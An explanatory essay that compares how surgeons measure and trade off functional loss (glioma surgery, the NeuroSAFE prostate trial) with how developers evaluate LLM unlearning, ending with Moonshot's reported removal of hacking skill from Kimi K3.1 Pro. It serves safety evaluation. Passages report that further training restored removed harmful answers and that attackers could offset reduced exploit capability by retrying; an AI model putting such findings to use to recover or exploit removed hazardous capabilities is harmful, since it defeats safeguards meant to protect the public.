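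Neuropsychological tests are finer because the patient performs specific tasks, such as recalling a list of words. A full set takes too long for routine care, so some hospitals use the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a brief screening test scored out of 30. In *The clinical and neurocognitive functional changes with awake brain mapping for gliomas*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave it to patients in Xi'an before awake surgery, at discharge and three months later. The average score rose from 20.0 to 21.9 and then to 26.7. Over the same three months, the average Karnofsky score fell from 97.0 to 95.5.

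The improvement is hard to interpret. Patients took the first test within two days of brain surgery, when swelling and fear could have lowered their scores. Practice may also have helped, because the third test used the same version as the first. There was no comparison group. The average also doesn't show individual losses, and 12 of the 80 patients still had a motor or language deficit at three months.

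Patients can also report on themselves, but surgeons often don't ask systematically. In the survey *Level I and II deficits* (Vooijs, Robertson and colleagues, 2024), 82% of the neurosurgeons who answered the question assessed quality of life after surgery, but 51% relied on their own impression and only 23% used the most popular questionnaire. Questionnaires can also miss deficits, because brain damage can leave people unaware of what they have lost.

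Returning to work tests many abilities at once, under time pressure. Duffau argues that standard examinations miss subtle losses that disrupt family and working life, and reports that 93–94% of patients returned to their jobs after awake surgery. Among students, 95% graduated. The figures are high, but many of the patients had slow-growing tumours and, as with Duffau's other results, there was no control group. Whether someone returns to work also depends on age, money and the employer. Duffau found that patients who returned to work lived longer, but this could be because a slower-growing tumour makes both more likely.

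### Early and lasting deficits

The number of deficits a study finds depends heavily on when doctors look for them. *The Impact of ioMRI on Glioblastoma Resection and Clinical Outcomes* counted them five days and three months after surgery. *Factors affecting the extent of resection and neurological outcomes following transopercular resection* had a longer follow-up, in patients with tumours of the insula, a deep fold of the brain.

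| Patients | Soon after surgery | About three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 with glioblastoma in motor areas | 28% | 13% | not given |
| 59 with glioblastoma in language areas | 42% | 15% | not given |
| 66 with insular glioma | 45% | 22% (at three to six months) | 11% |

Most early deficits come from swelling or bruising and clear up. Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern for thinking and memory, where most patients return to their earlier level. A study that tests patients only in the first week will make an operation look much more harmful than it was. In the insular series, deaths and missed visits may also explain a little of the fall in deficits, because a patient who has died no longer counts as having one.

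Waiting longer brings a different error when the tumour grows fast. The share of patients with a new deficit at time $t$ is roughly

$$D(t) = L + T(t) + G(t),$$

where $L$ is the share with lasting damage from the surgery, $T(t)$ is the share whose temporary damage hasn't yet cleared, and $G(t)$ is the share with damage from regrowth or later treatment. $T$ falls with time and $G$ rises. With a slow-growing glioma, a surgeon can wait until $T$ is nearly zero and $G$ is still small. With glioblastoma there may be no such date, which probably explains why deficits in GLIOMAP became more common between three and six months.

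Researchers also define "transient" differently. Wang and colleagues in Xi'an called deficits transient if they lasted less than seven days and persistent if they lasted three months. A deficit that resolved after six weeks would fit neither definition, but it would count as transient in a study from Innsbruck described below.

### What surgeons call a minor deficit

Vooijs and colleagues received replies from 395 neurosurgeons in 46 countries. About 240 of them sorted a list of problems into major deficits, minor deficits and minor cognitive deficits. Of these, 87% classed the loss of gross movement as major, and about 70% said the same of anomia, the inability to name things.

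The surgeons agreed much less about smaller losses. Only one problem, the loss of a quarter of the visual field, counted as minor for more than half of them. Trouble with grammar was minor for 44%, and fewer than a third put any one problem in the "minor cognitive" group. Many problems, including poor long-term memory and difficulty with social relationships, appeared often under both "major" and "minor cognitive".

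Yet 96% of the surgeons who answered a related question said that a minor cognitive deficit would never be acceptable in exchange for removing the whole visible tumour. They agreed on this rule but not on what it covers. When asked about particular abilities, such as planning, surgeons gave answers that averaged close to the middle of a five-point scale. So if two hospitals each report "no major deficits", their patients may still have had quite different losses. The survey included only surgeons, so Vooijs and colleagues suggest asking patients next.

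Published grades have the same problem, because studies define them differently. Gerritsen and colleagues give their best grade to patients with no more than 0.2 ml of tumour left and no worsening on the NIH Stroke Scale (NIHSS). *Radiotherapy and survival in elderly grade 4 glioma patients* uses the same grades but allows 1 ml of tumour and also counts a ten-point drop in the Karnofsky score, which rates daily functioning, as a loss. Some patients would get the best grade in one study but not in the other.

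### New deficits and survival

Patients who wake up with a new deficit after glioblastoma surgery tend to die sooner. *Association of Surgically Acquired Motor and Language Deficits on Overall Survival* (McGirt et al., 2009) reviewed 306 patients at one hospital. Median survival was 12.8 months without a new deficit, 9.6 months with a new language deficit and 9.0 months with a new motor deficit. The groups had similar amounts of tumour removed and similar treatment afterwards. But only 34 patients had new deficits, so the exact figures are uncertain.

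Later studies mostly agree. Rahman, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of new or worsened postoperative neurological deficits on survival*, studied 115 patients and found a median survival of 9.2 months with a new deficit and 14.7 months without one. A new deficit cancelled any survival benefit from removing 95% of the tumour. *FLAIRectomy* describes a similar result from Aabedi and colleagues' study of 228 patients, in which patients over 60 with a new deficit lived a median of 11.6 months regardless of how much tumour the surgeon had removed. Krašovec and colleagues found no significant link between worse language and survival, but too few of their patients got worse for this to be strong evidence against one.

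Gerritsen and colleagues looked at resection and function together and found that patients with a complete resection and no loss of function on the NIHSS lived longest, a median of 22.0 months. Chen and colleagues cite 19 months for these patients, but in Gerritsen's study that is the median for everyone with a complete resection, including those who lost function.

It is less clear whether temporary deficits affect survival. Rahman and colleagues found shorter survival even in patients who had recovered by the first follow-up visit, but there were only about 14 of them. Klingenschmid, Demetz and colleagues (2026), in *A Permanent but Not Transient Postoperative Deficit Has Impact on OS*, followed 496 glioma patients in Innsbruck and found no link between temporary deficits and shorter survival. Lasting deficits were associated with shorter survival in patients whose tumours lacked the IDH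 mutation, a group that includes glioblastoma. These patients lived 20 months on average with a lasting deficit and 32 without. Those with a deficit that was new at the follow-up visit, three to six months after surgery, lived 14 months on average, compared with 29 for those without one.

None of this proves that deficits shorten lives. A tumour that has grown into a critical area is harder to remove and more likely to leave a deficit, and it may be more dangerous in itself. In Innsbruck, patients without the mutation lived 16 months if the tumour was in an eloquent area and 22 if it was elsewhere. A deficit that first appears months after surgery may be an early sign of regrowth, in which case the tumour causes both the deficit and the death.

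Nearly a fifth of the patients in the Innsbruck study had only a biopsy, so a resection can't have caused their deficits. Klingenschmid and colleagues also call the link with survival independent, but the methods they list compare groups without adjusting for other differences.

A deficit could still shorten life by limiting treatment, because doctors decide on radiotherapy and chemotherapy partly by how well a patient functions. This explanation fits McGirt's patients poorly, since those with and without a deficit received similar treatment. No trial will settle the question, because doctors can't randomly assign patients to brain damage.

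Surgeons have good reason to avoid deficits whether or not deficits affect survival. Klingenschmid and colleagues found no link between the two in patients with the IDH mutation, but those patients lived nearly eight years on average, which is a long time to live with a deficit.

### Knowledge holes

Much like the Karnofsky scale, a general benchmark for models covers so much that a serious loss in one area hardly changes the total. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such losses. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the material to be removed doesn't contain the answer.

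They found the questions in three steps:

1. A language model picked keywords from each harmful passage and wrote harmless questions around them. A passage on mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Ko and colleagues call these questions adjacent.
2. A second model learned by trial and error to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model gave it 10 points for a valid question that produced gibberish, fewer points for a question that got a better answer, and none for an invalid question. It also earned points for variety. Ko and colleagues call the results latent questions.
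3. Another model discarded invalid questions and any whose answers appeared in the harmful passages.

They tested four unlearning methods. They used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and the other three to remove harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. LLMU adds training on irrelevant replies, and NPOGD trains the model to disprefer the harmful answers. In the table, the scores for the open-ended benchmark and the adjacent questions are marks out of 10 from a judge model.

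| Method | Broad academic exam | Open-ended benchmark | Adjacent questions | Adjacent answers with the lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% to 57.4% | 7.3 to 7.0 | 7.8 to 4.5 | 46% |
| GAKL | 53.5% to 51.6% | 6.7 to 5.5 | 7.3 to 2.3 | 75% |
| LLMU | 53.5% to 51.2% | 6.7 to 5.1 | 7.3 to 3.5 | 39% |
| NPOGD | 53.5% to 53.6% | 6.7 to 6.0 | 7.3 to 3.7 | 32% |

The multiple-choice academic exam showed almost none of the damage. The open-ended benchmark showed some of it for three of the methods, probably because a model that can still pick the right letter may no longer be able to write a coherent answer. Neither benchmark showed much for RMU, even though the RMU model couldn't explain how virology relates to medicine or molecular biology, a question a student might ask.

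On the latent questions, 98.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest mark. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already made the model fail during the search, so this figure shows that the search can find such questions, not how often the model fails in general. The adjacent questions give a better idea of how common failure is, because nobody chose them by looking at the unlearned model's answers. Even there, the filter for RMU checked for overlap with only 200 sample passages, so some of the "holes" may be knowledge that the method was supposed to remove.

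Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by retraining the LLMU model on the failed questions, using its original answers as a guide. The adjacent score returned to normal, but the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 90%. A different form of retraining raised that share to only 10%, but a new search still found many holes.

In another attempt, they added questions the model had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. The share of adjacent answers with the lowest mark began at 39%, then was 8% after the first round, 65% after the second and 28% after the third. A developer who had tested only after the first round would have thought the problem nearly solved. These results come from single runs, so some of the swings may be due to chance.

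### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

A model can also fail a question it otherwise answers correctly because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA2*, call the ability to cope with such text forget-adjacent utility. In their example, a model treated with RMU correctly said that chlorophyll makes plants green, but gave a nonsensical answer when the same question followed a harmless preface with terms such as "biosecurity".

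They measure the loss as

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = U_{\text{ret}} - U_{\text{adj}},$$

where $U_{\text{ret}}$ is accuracy on ordinary harmless questions and $U_{\text{adj}}$ is accuracy on harmless questions with hazardous-sounding material nearby. Their study uses three tests. One inserts a little of this material into an exam question, and another puts a whole question from the WMDP hazard benchmark in front of it. The last gives the model the same exam question twice, once after a harmless cue and once after a cue close to the removed subject. This pairing shows whether the subject of the cue causes the failure, since any added text might distract a model.

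The second test gave the clearest result. RMU lowered accuracy on the plain exam only from 58.1% to 56.5%. With a hazard question in front, the original model scored 55.9% and the treated model scored 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The treated model therefore kept about 95% of its above-chance accuracy on the plain exam, but only about 15% with the hazard question. A hospital biosafety officer who pastes in a long document and asks a simple question about it could easily run into this failure.

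Ling and colleagues blame the random direction in which RMU pushes the model's activations. Their method, RA2, instead pulls activations on hazardous text towards the nearest of 5,000 points collected from harmless text. With RA2, the model forgot a similar amount, and its accuracy with a hazard question in front was 42.2%. When they reversed only the pull, the model forgot just as much, but its accuracy on this test dropped from 43.0% to 24.0%, which is good evidence that the direction matters. Even with RA2, though, the model lost nearly half of its above-chance accuracy.

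General benchmarks don't always miss the damage. In a second model, Qwen3-8B, RMU also lowered accuracy on the plain exam, from 72.9% to 57.3%.

### Damage grows with closeness

Both studies looked for damage near the removed subject, and there is direct evidence that damage concentrates there. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, then compared the model's answers before and after unlearning. Answers worsened more for examples closer to the forget set.

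One study's main tests used a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about real people and still answer questions about neighbouring facts. One existing method left accuracy on a broad academic exam unchanged at 63.3%, but lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 87.6 to 61.4.

Xu and colleagues then trained more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set. This raised the score on neighbouring facts by about six points with each of two training algorithms, and forgetting hardly changed. The gain suggests that damage is concentrated near the forget set, since choosing the closest examples would have made little difference if the damage were even. Rinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with RippleBench. The targets in Xu's study were facts about people, however, and a hazardous capability may have less obvious neighbours.

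The search by Ko and colleagues also found failures on subjects with no clear connection to the harmful material. A developer who tested only subjects close to the target would miss these failures.

### A plan for testing

Together, the surgical and machine-learning evidence suggests that testing should start before the removal. Surgeons at UCSF test each patient's language beforehand and drop the items the patient already gets wrong. A developer can do the same with the original model, but should then run it again on the remaining questions. Suppose a model answers each question correctly four times in five, at random. If the developer keeps only the questions the model got right on the first run, the model will get about a fifth of them wrong on the second, even though nothing has been removed yet. Without that second run, the developer would blame the removal for those errors.

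The developer should also write down in advance which losses count as serious. The neurosurgeons' survey shows what happens when nobody does this. The people who depend on the model should help decide, because they know which errors would stop them from working.

The test should include enough questions on each topic close to the removed subject to show whether performance on it has collapsed. For more distant topics, a few questions on each of many topics will reveal general damage, and existing benchmarks supply these questions. Some of them should appear twice, once alone and once after text about the removed subject, as in Ling's tests. An automatic search like Ko's can look for unexpected failures, but its results should be listed separately because they don't show how often failures occur.

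Exam questions aren't enough because they can miss losses that affect real work, which is also why surgeons check whether patients return to their jobs. If the removed subject is virology, hospital pharmacists and infection-control nurses could supply tasks from their recent work. If it is hacking, security staff could ask the model to explain a suspicious log or repair a known flaw. These professionals should judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Afterwards, the developer can ask them whether they would still use the model with the subject removed.

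The last step is to repeat the tests after any later training. Further training can repair damage, move it or bring back the removed capability, although a model doesn't heal with time alone as a patient does. The original model should get the same later training, so that comparing the two models shows only the effect of the removal.

### An illustration with bread

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to bake bread. Brewing and pastry-making are closely related skills, because brewing also uses yeast and pastry-making also uses dough.

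| Harmless questions | Topics and questions per topic | Original | After removal | Original after later training | Treated after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewing, pastry and other close subjects | 30 topics, 20 each | 80% | 56% | 79% | 62% |
| Other cooking and food chemistry | 50 topics, 6 each | 82% | 76% | 82% | 78% |
| Everything else | 300 topics, 2 each | 78% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
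| Everything else, after a paragraph about bread | the same 600 questions | 77% | 52% | 77% | 60% |

How much a user loses depends on what that user asks. For a user $u$, the average loss is

$$L_u = \sum_b w_{u,b}\,\big(A_b^{\text{original}} - A_b^{\text{treated}}\big),$$

where $A_b$ is accuracy in subject group $b$ and $w_{u,b}$ is the share of the user's questions that fall in that group. Suppose that a general benchmark draws 2% of its questions from the close subjects, 8% from other cooking and 90% from everything else. Its score falls by 1.9 points. A home brewer whose questions divide 60%, 30% and 10% loses 16.3 points. The formula leaves out the last row of the table, which affects anyone who mentions bread while asking about something else.

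If the answers are independent, the 24-point fall in the close subjects is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The one-point fall in everything else could easily be chance. Each topic has only 20 questions, so its result is uncertain by nearly 30 points. The test can therefore detect a large drop in brewing scores but not a small one.

Now suppose that brewers supply 40 real problems, such as a batch of beer that has stopped fermenting, and that each needs two separate facts. If the model gets each fact right 80% of the time, it will solve about 64% of the problems, or 26. If it gets each fact right only 56% of the time, it will solve about 31%, or 13. The loss is 33 points on the problems, compared with 24 on the questions, because the model fails a problem if it gets either fact wrong.

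The later training in the table, which might be a routine update on customer-service conversations, shrinks the brewer's loss from 16.3 points to 11.5. The developer should test the model on bread again before counting this as an improvement, because the training that restored harmless answers in Ko's experiment also restored harmful ones.

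## Choosing how much to remove

In the bread example, a home brewer would want a lighter removal, and a developer who was seriously worried about bread would want a heavier one. Tests can show what would be lost with each option, but a person still has to choose between them.

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning as a trade-off between forgetting and retention, in which the best available results form a Pareto frontier. A result is on the frontier if no other available result improves one of the two without worsening the other. The developer can discard the other results and pick one on the frontier, called the operating point.

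A better method can improve the whole trade-off between removing a capability and preserving the others, so it makes sense to look for one before accepting a painful choice. Liu and colleagues consider a developer who has noticed one bad answer and has to find the training examples behind it. They compare the bad answer's gradient with that of each training example, then put examples with similar gradients in the forget set and those with opposite gradients in the retain set. They report better trade-offs than with other ways of picking the examples.

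### Caps and weights

Let $a$ stand for how aggressive the removal is, $R(a)$ for the residual hazard and $C(a)$ for the collateral loss. As $a$ rises, $R$ falls and $C$ rises.

Breast surgeons cap the residual and keep the loss as small as they can:

$$\text{minimise } C(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(a) \le R_{\max}.$$

Under the American rule, the surgeon usually operates again if tumour reaches the inked edge of the removed tissue, but has no reason to cut wider once that edge is clear. This works because the surgeon can remove the whole breast if smaller operations keep failing.

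Surgeons who remove gliomas from awake patients do the opposite. They cap the loss and remove as much tumour as the cap allows:

$$\text{minimise } R(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(a) \le C_{\max}.$$

Glioma cells spread past the tumor's visible edge, so no operation could be sure of removing them all, and a patient might lose the ability to speak if the surgeon tried. Surgeons therefore limit how much function they risk. Most unlearning researchers also limit how much of a model's other capabilities they are willing to lose. Some set a loose limit, as Deeb and Roger did, and others set a very tight one, as Sondej and Yang did.

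A cap is easy to state and check, but it can lead to odd choices near the limit. A developer who has reached the permitted loss of general ability will refuse to give up another tenth of a per cent, even if that would halve the remaining hazard. If the cap is on the remaining hazard instead, the developer will stop on reaching it, even if a little more could be removed without any further loss of general ability.

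The alternative is to put a weight on each side and minimise the total cost,

$$J(a) = H\,R(a) + V\,C(a),$$

where $H$ is the harm from one unit of residual hazard and $V$ is the value of one unit of lost ability. Making the removal slightly more aggressive changes the cost at the rate

$$J'(a) = H\,R'(a) + V\,C'(a).$$

The first term is negative, because the hazard falls, and the second is positive. As long as the sum is negative, more removal is worthwhile. The developer should stop when it reaches zero, which happens when

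$$\frac{-R'(a)}{C'(a)} = \frac{V}{H}.$$

The left side is the hazard removed for each further unit of ability lost. The right side is the smallest reduction in hazard that would justify losing that unit. The best amount to remove is where the two sides are equal, if each unit of ability lost removes less hazard than the one before.

Every cap on lost ability implies a weight of this kind. If a developer stops at a 5% loss when losing another 1% would remove two more points of hazard, they are treating that 1% of the model's ability as worth at least two points of hazard, perhaps without having thought about it.

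### A worked example with GPT-2 Medium

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this formula. The researchers taught GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, facts about invented authors, then compared nine ways of making it forget some of those facts. They measured leakage as the share of test prompts that still drew out something very close to a forgotten answer, and loss as perplexity on the facts the model should keep. Perplexity is 1 for perfect prediction and higher for anything worse.

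The paper's own method, GraphSU, searches for other training examples that could let the model reconstruct a forgotten fact, and applies weaker forgetting to those too. When the aim was to remove whole answers, four of the nine methods lay on the frontier. One of the four leaked on 99.88% of prompts, so the table lists the other three.

| Method | Leakage | Perplexity | Points of leakage removed per unit of perplexity, compared with the row above |
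|---|---|---|---|
| SELU | 92.88% | 1.29 | – |
| GraphSU | 46.83% | 3.27 | 23.3 |
| GRU | 38.13% | 79.11 | 0.11 |

Moving from SELU to GraphSU reduces leakage by 46.05 points and raises perplexity by 1.98 units. Moving from GraphSU to GRU reduces leakage by only 8.70 more points and raises perplexity by another 75.84 units. GraphSU is therefore the best trade-off of the three whenever a one-unit rise in perplexity is as bad as a rise in leakage of between 0.11 and 23.3 points.

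Caps would usually lead to the same choice here. Khan and colleagues set a perplexity limit of 10, which selects GraphSU, while a limit of 2 would select SELU. A developer who instead capped leakage at 50% would also choose GraphSU. With a cap of 40%, the developer would have to accept GRU, which badly damages the model, and no method would meet a cap of 30%.

The example shows how to make the choice, but its figures can't be used to set a safe level of removal. The three points come from three different algorithms, not one algorithm at three strengths, so a developer can't assume that intermediate points exist. The first point also involves no real removal. In a related experiment, Khan and colleagues found that the untreated model leaked on 91.25% of prompts, slightly fewer than with SELU.

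Much of the damage also doesn't show up in perplexity. In that related experiment, a version of GraphSU finished with a perplexity of 9.95, just inside the limit, but its score for matching the right answers on retained facts fell from 72.6 to 30.3. A developer who checked only perplexity would have approved the model despite this loss.

Even the trade-off ratio depends on the scale. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that training minimises, the trade-off in moving to GraphSU is 18 times as favourable as in moving to GRU, rather than 200 times. GraphSU still comes out ahead, but over a much narrower range of weights.

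The figures also don't carry over to other models. On the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, GraphSU lowered leakage to 13.33% at a perplexity of 1.96, while GRU left it at 93.33%. Khan and colleagues describe their limit of 10 as a practical guardrail, not a universal cutoff. They tested leakage only with prompts and did not retrain the models to see what came back. Since a leaked fact about an invented author harms nobody, the experiment can't help set $H$.

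### Where the stopping condition fails

The weights are usually guesses. $V$ differs between a home brewer and someone who never asks about food, and $H$ depends on what attackers would do with the model. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the ratio $V/H$ could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. A developer can at least work out the best operating point for the highest and lowest plausible ratios. If the frontier bends as sharply as it does for GPT-2 Medium, the same point may be best for most of the plausible ratios. If it bends gently, the best choice could be anything from light to drastic removal, depending on the ratio.

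The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. Suppose releasing a model adds a chance of an attack that kills a million people. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and if it is one in a million, the expected toll is one. No benchmark can distinguish between these two probabilities. The formula also treats losing 100 lives for certain as equal to a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million, but many people would go further to prevent the second because a society might not recover from it.

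The hazard may not even be proportional to $R$. An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon has to get every step right, so removing knowledge of one step could be enough to stop them, or could achieve nothing if a textbook covers that step. A cap on the residual is easier to defend for hazards like this, although choosing the cap involves the same guesswork. A cap also rules out releasing a model that exceeds it, however useful the model is.

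The stopping condition also assumes that function declines smoothly as more is removed, but the decline often comes in steps. A surgeon may cut several millimetres without harm and then sever a bundle of fibres with the next one. The earlier rate of loss would not have predicted this, which is one reason surgeons keep a small distance from positive sites. In a model, a developer may have only a few options, such as deleting a module or leaving it in.

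Steps can also make a developer stop too soon. Suppose there are three options and one unit of loss is worth seven points of hazard.

| Option | Hazard | Loss | Total cost with $H = 1$ and $V = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Moderate removal | 60 | 5 | 95 |
| Full removal | 10 | 10 | 80 |

A developer who tried moderate removal first would see the weighted total rise and go back to no removal, even though full removal has the lowest total. With only three options, computing the total for each is safer. Moderate removal lies above the straight line between the other two, so no choice of weights would make it best. It could still be the best option under a cap on the loss, for example if the developer can't tolerate a loss of more than six units.

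### NeuroSAFE PROOF

Surgeons removing a prostate have to decide whether to spare the nerve bundles beside it, and they have usually decided before operating. Scans and biopsies are poor at predicting whether the tumour has grown out of the gland. Greg Shaw, the senior author of the NeuroSAFE PROOF trial, says that surgeons therefore lean towards controlling the cancer. "We don't spare nerves when we could have," Shaw says in MIMS's *Nerve-sparing technique preserves erectile function after RARP*. (RARP is robot-assisted radical prostatectomy, the removal of the prostate with a surgical robot.)

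The trial compared that practice with a staged one. According to the trial's protocol, *NeuroSAFE PROOF*, surgeons in the standard group planned the nerve-sparing from scans, clinical information and a physical examination. In the NeuroSAFE group, they first spared the nerves on both sides, whatever the plan had recommended, and removed more tissue on a side only if its frozen sections were significantly positive. *Intraoperative Techniques Aiding Margin Assessment and Nerve Sparing During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (Kisiała, Czyczerska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pathologist's answer takes about 35 minutes on average, during which the surgeon continues with other parts of the operation.

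*Effect of NeuroSAFE-guided RARP versus standard RARP on erectile function* (Dinneen, Almeida-Magana and colleagues, 2025) reports results from five British hospitals. The investigators recruited 407 men between 2019 and 2022, and 381 had surgery. All had good erectile function beforehand, scoring at least 22 out of 25 on a standard questionnaire.

Twelve months after surgery, the average score was 12.7 in the NeuroSAFE group and 9.7 in the standard group. The adjusted difference was 3.2 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.8). Both averages are far below 22, so the staged method reduced the loss but didn't come close to preventing it. In an announcement, University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2025) said that almost twice as many men preserved their erectile function with NeuroSAFE.

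The NeuroSAFE group also had better bladder control at three months, but the difference was not significant by six months. Serious complications were about equally common, affecting six men in the NeuroSAFE group and five in the other. The benefit for erectile function was larger among men whose plan had not recommended sparing the nerves on both sides. These men made up about two-thirds of the trial, which suggests that surgeons remove a lot of healthy tissue as a precaution.

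This is good evidence of a functional benefit, because the men were randomly assigned to one operation or the other. They did not know which group they were in, but after surgery their doctors told them whether their nerves had been spared. Since the men scored themselves, knowing this could have affected their answers. Kisiała and colleagues add that the surgeons were experienced, so hospitals new to the technique may get worse results.

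The trial provides much less evidence about the cancer. Its main and secondary outcomes all measured function, and Dinneen and colleagues' summary of the results does not give margin rates for either group. Kisiała and colleagues conclude from other studies that NeuroSAFE probably improves margin control and has not clearly led to more recurrences. But most of those studies used old records to compare NeuroSAFE patients with earlier patients, whose tumours may have been different. Frozen sections also miss some positive margins and cover only part of the gland.

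The trial also could not have shown a difference in recurrence, because the median follow-up was 12.3 months and prostate cancer can take many years to return. If sparing more nerves leaves more tumour behind, the harm would appear long after the benefit. Four men died within a year, two in each group, but none died from prostate cancer or the surgery, according to CancerNetwork's *NeuroSAFE Improves Erectile Function, Urinary Continence in Prostate Cancer*.

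A later analysis of the same trial puts an explicit weight on the benefit. Wang, Almeida–Magana and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-utility of NeuroSAFE-guided RARP Versus Standard RARP*, found that NeuroSAFE cost the health service £827 more per patient and added about 0.03 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \lambda \times 0.0316 - £827,$$

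where $\lambda$ is what the health service will pay for one QALY and 0.0316 is the gain before rounding. At £25,000, the lower British threshold, NeuroSAFE loses £38 per patient. At the upper threshold of £35,000, it gains £278.

The choice therefore changes within the official range of weights, but uncertainty about the benefit matters more. The confidence interval for the QALY gain is −0.01 to 0.21, and the estimated probability that NeuroSAFE is worth its price rises only from 53% at the lower threshold to 56% at the higher one. The analysis also stops at 12 months, so it barely accounts for any cancer surgeons may have left behind.

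### Removing a capability in stages

NeuroSAFE improved the outcome without anyone having to decide that function mattered more than before. The surgeons just had better information when they decided whether to cut. A developer could work in a similar way:

1. Write down the largest acceptable residual hazard and the largest acceptable loss before starting, along with the tests for each.
2. Divide the hazardous subject into parts, such as growing a virus and altering it, and save a copy of the original model.
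3. Remove a little from every part, using a method that spares adjacent knowledge.
4. Test each part separately, first with questions and then with a relearning test.
5. Remove more only in the parts that fail, starting again from the saved copy so that damage from earlier attempts doesn't build up.
6. Measure the collateral loss after each round. If it reaches its limit while the hazard is still too high, stop and restrict access to the model or don't release it.
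7. Confirm the result with questions and retraining data that played no part in the earlier rounds.

The last step matters because repeated testing makes a hazardous model more likely to pass at least once. Suppose a test wrongly clears a hazardous model 10% of the time, and the model is still too dangerous after each of five rounds. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

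Surgeons have to begin by removing too little, since they can't put tissue back. A developer can restore a saved copy of the model, and so can try either a milder or a more aggressive removal after each test. If the hazard falls steadily as the removal gets more aggressive, the quickest way to find the mildest acceptable setting is to test the middle one, rule out the settings on one side of it, and repeat with those that remain. With 15 settings, four tests will find the mildest acceptable one or show that there is none.

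Removing a capability in stages works better with unlearning than with data filtering, because each new filter requires another training run. A developer could test filters on small models first, or train a model with removable modules, as Roland and colleagues did. Deleting a module takes almost no computing, and the developer can restore it if it turns out to be harmless.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI gave an unusually detailed account of how it decided how much capability to remove from a commercial model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during this further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and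 to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores below come from Maier's account and Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

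| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the further training had added 57 points to K3's score, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Both versions of K3.1 Pro had three attempts at each task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the other version's three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may now be unable to do some of them in any number of attempts. For the rest, an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again.

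Moonshot only wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. It did not aim for a low score. Moonshot claims, Maier reports, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company capped the residual hazard, but it based the cap on what other companies had already released.

The best argument for this rule is that it counts only the harm a release adds. If attackers can already use a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another one does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The removal also meant that K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model on this test instead of above it. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, especially teams checking old software that seldom gets a security review. A stricter removal would have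 made the model less useful to them, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

Moonshot also published a score for the model it chose not to release. Without that score, nobody outside the company would know how little the removal achieved.

The main objection is that the rule compares abilities and ignores access. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a closed model and an open one with the same score are not equally dangerous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

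The cap also rises whenever another company releases a stronger model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that open models are now advancing quickly along the same path as closed ones. If every open-model developer followed Moonshot's rule, none would ever set a record, but the best open model could still become more dangerous every few months.

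The rule may also require very little. According to The Decoder, the Institute had estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. A typical open model, even if its developer removed nothing, would be behind closed models that had been public for three months, so the rule would affect only a company that had nearly caught up with closed ones.

Whether Moonshot chose well depends mostly on which models its release should be compared with. The release added little danger compared with closed models, but probably more compared with what anyone could download. NIST, the American standards agency, found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026, and K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test. DeepSeek's model narrows that gap, so the added danger may be modest, but that conclusion rests on one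 rival's score on one test.

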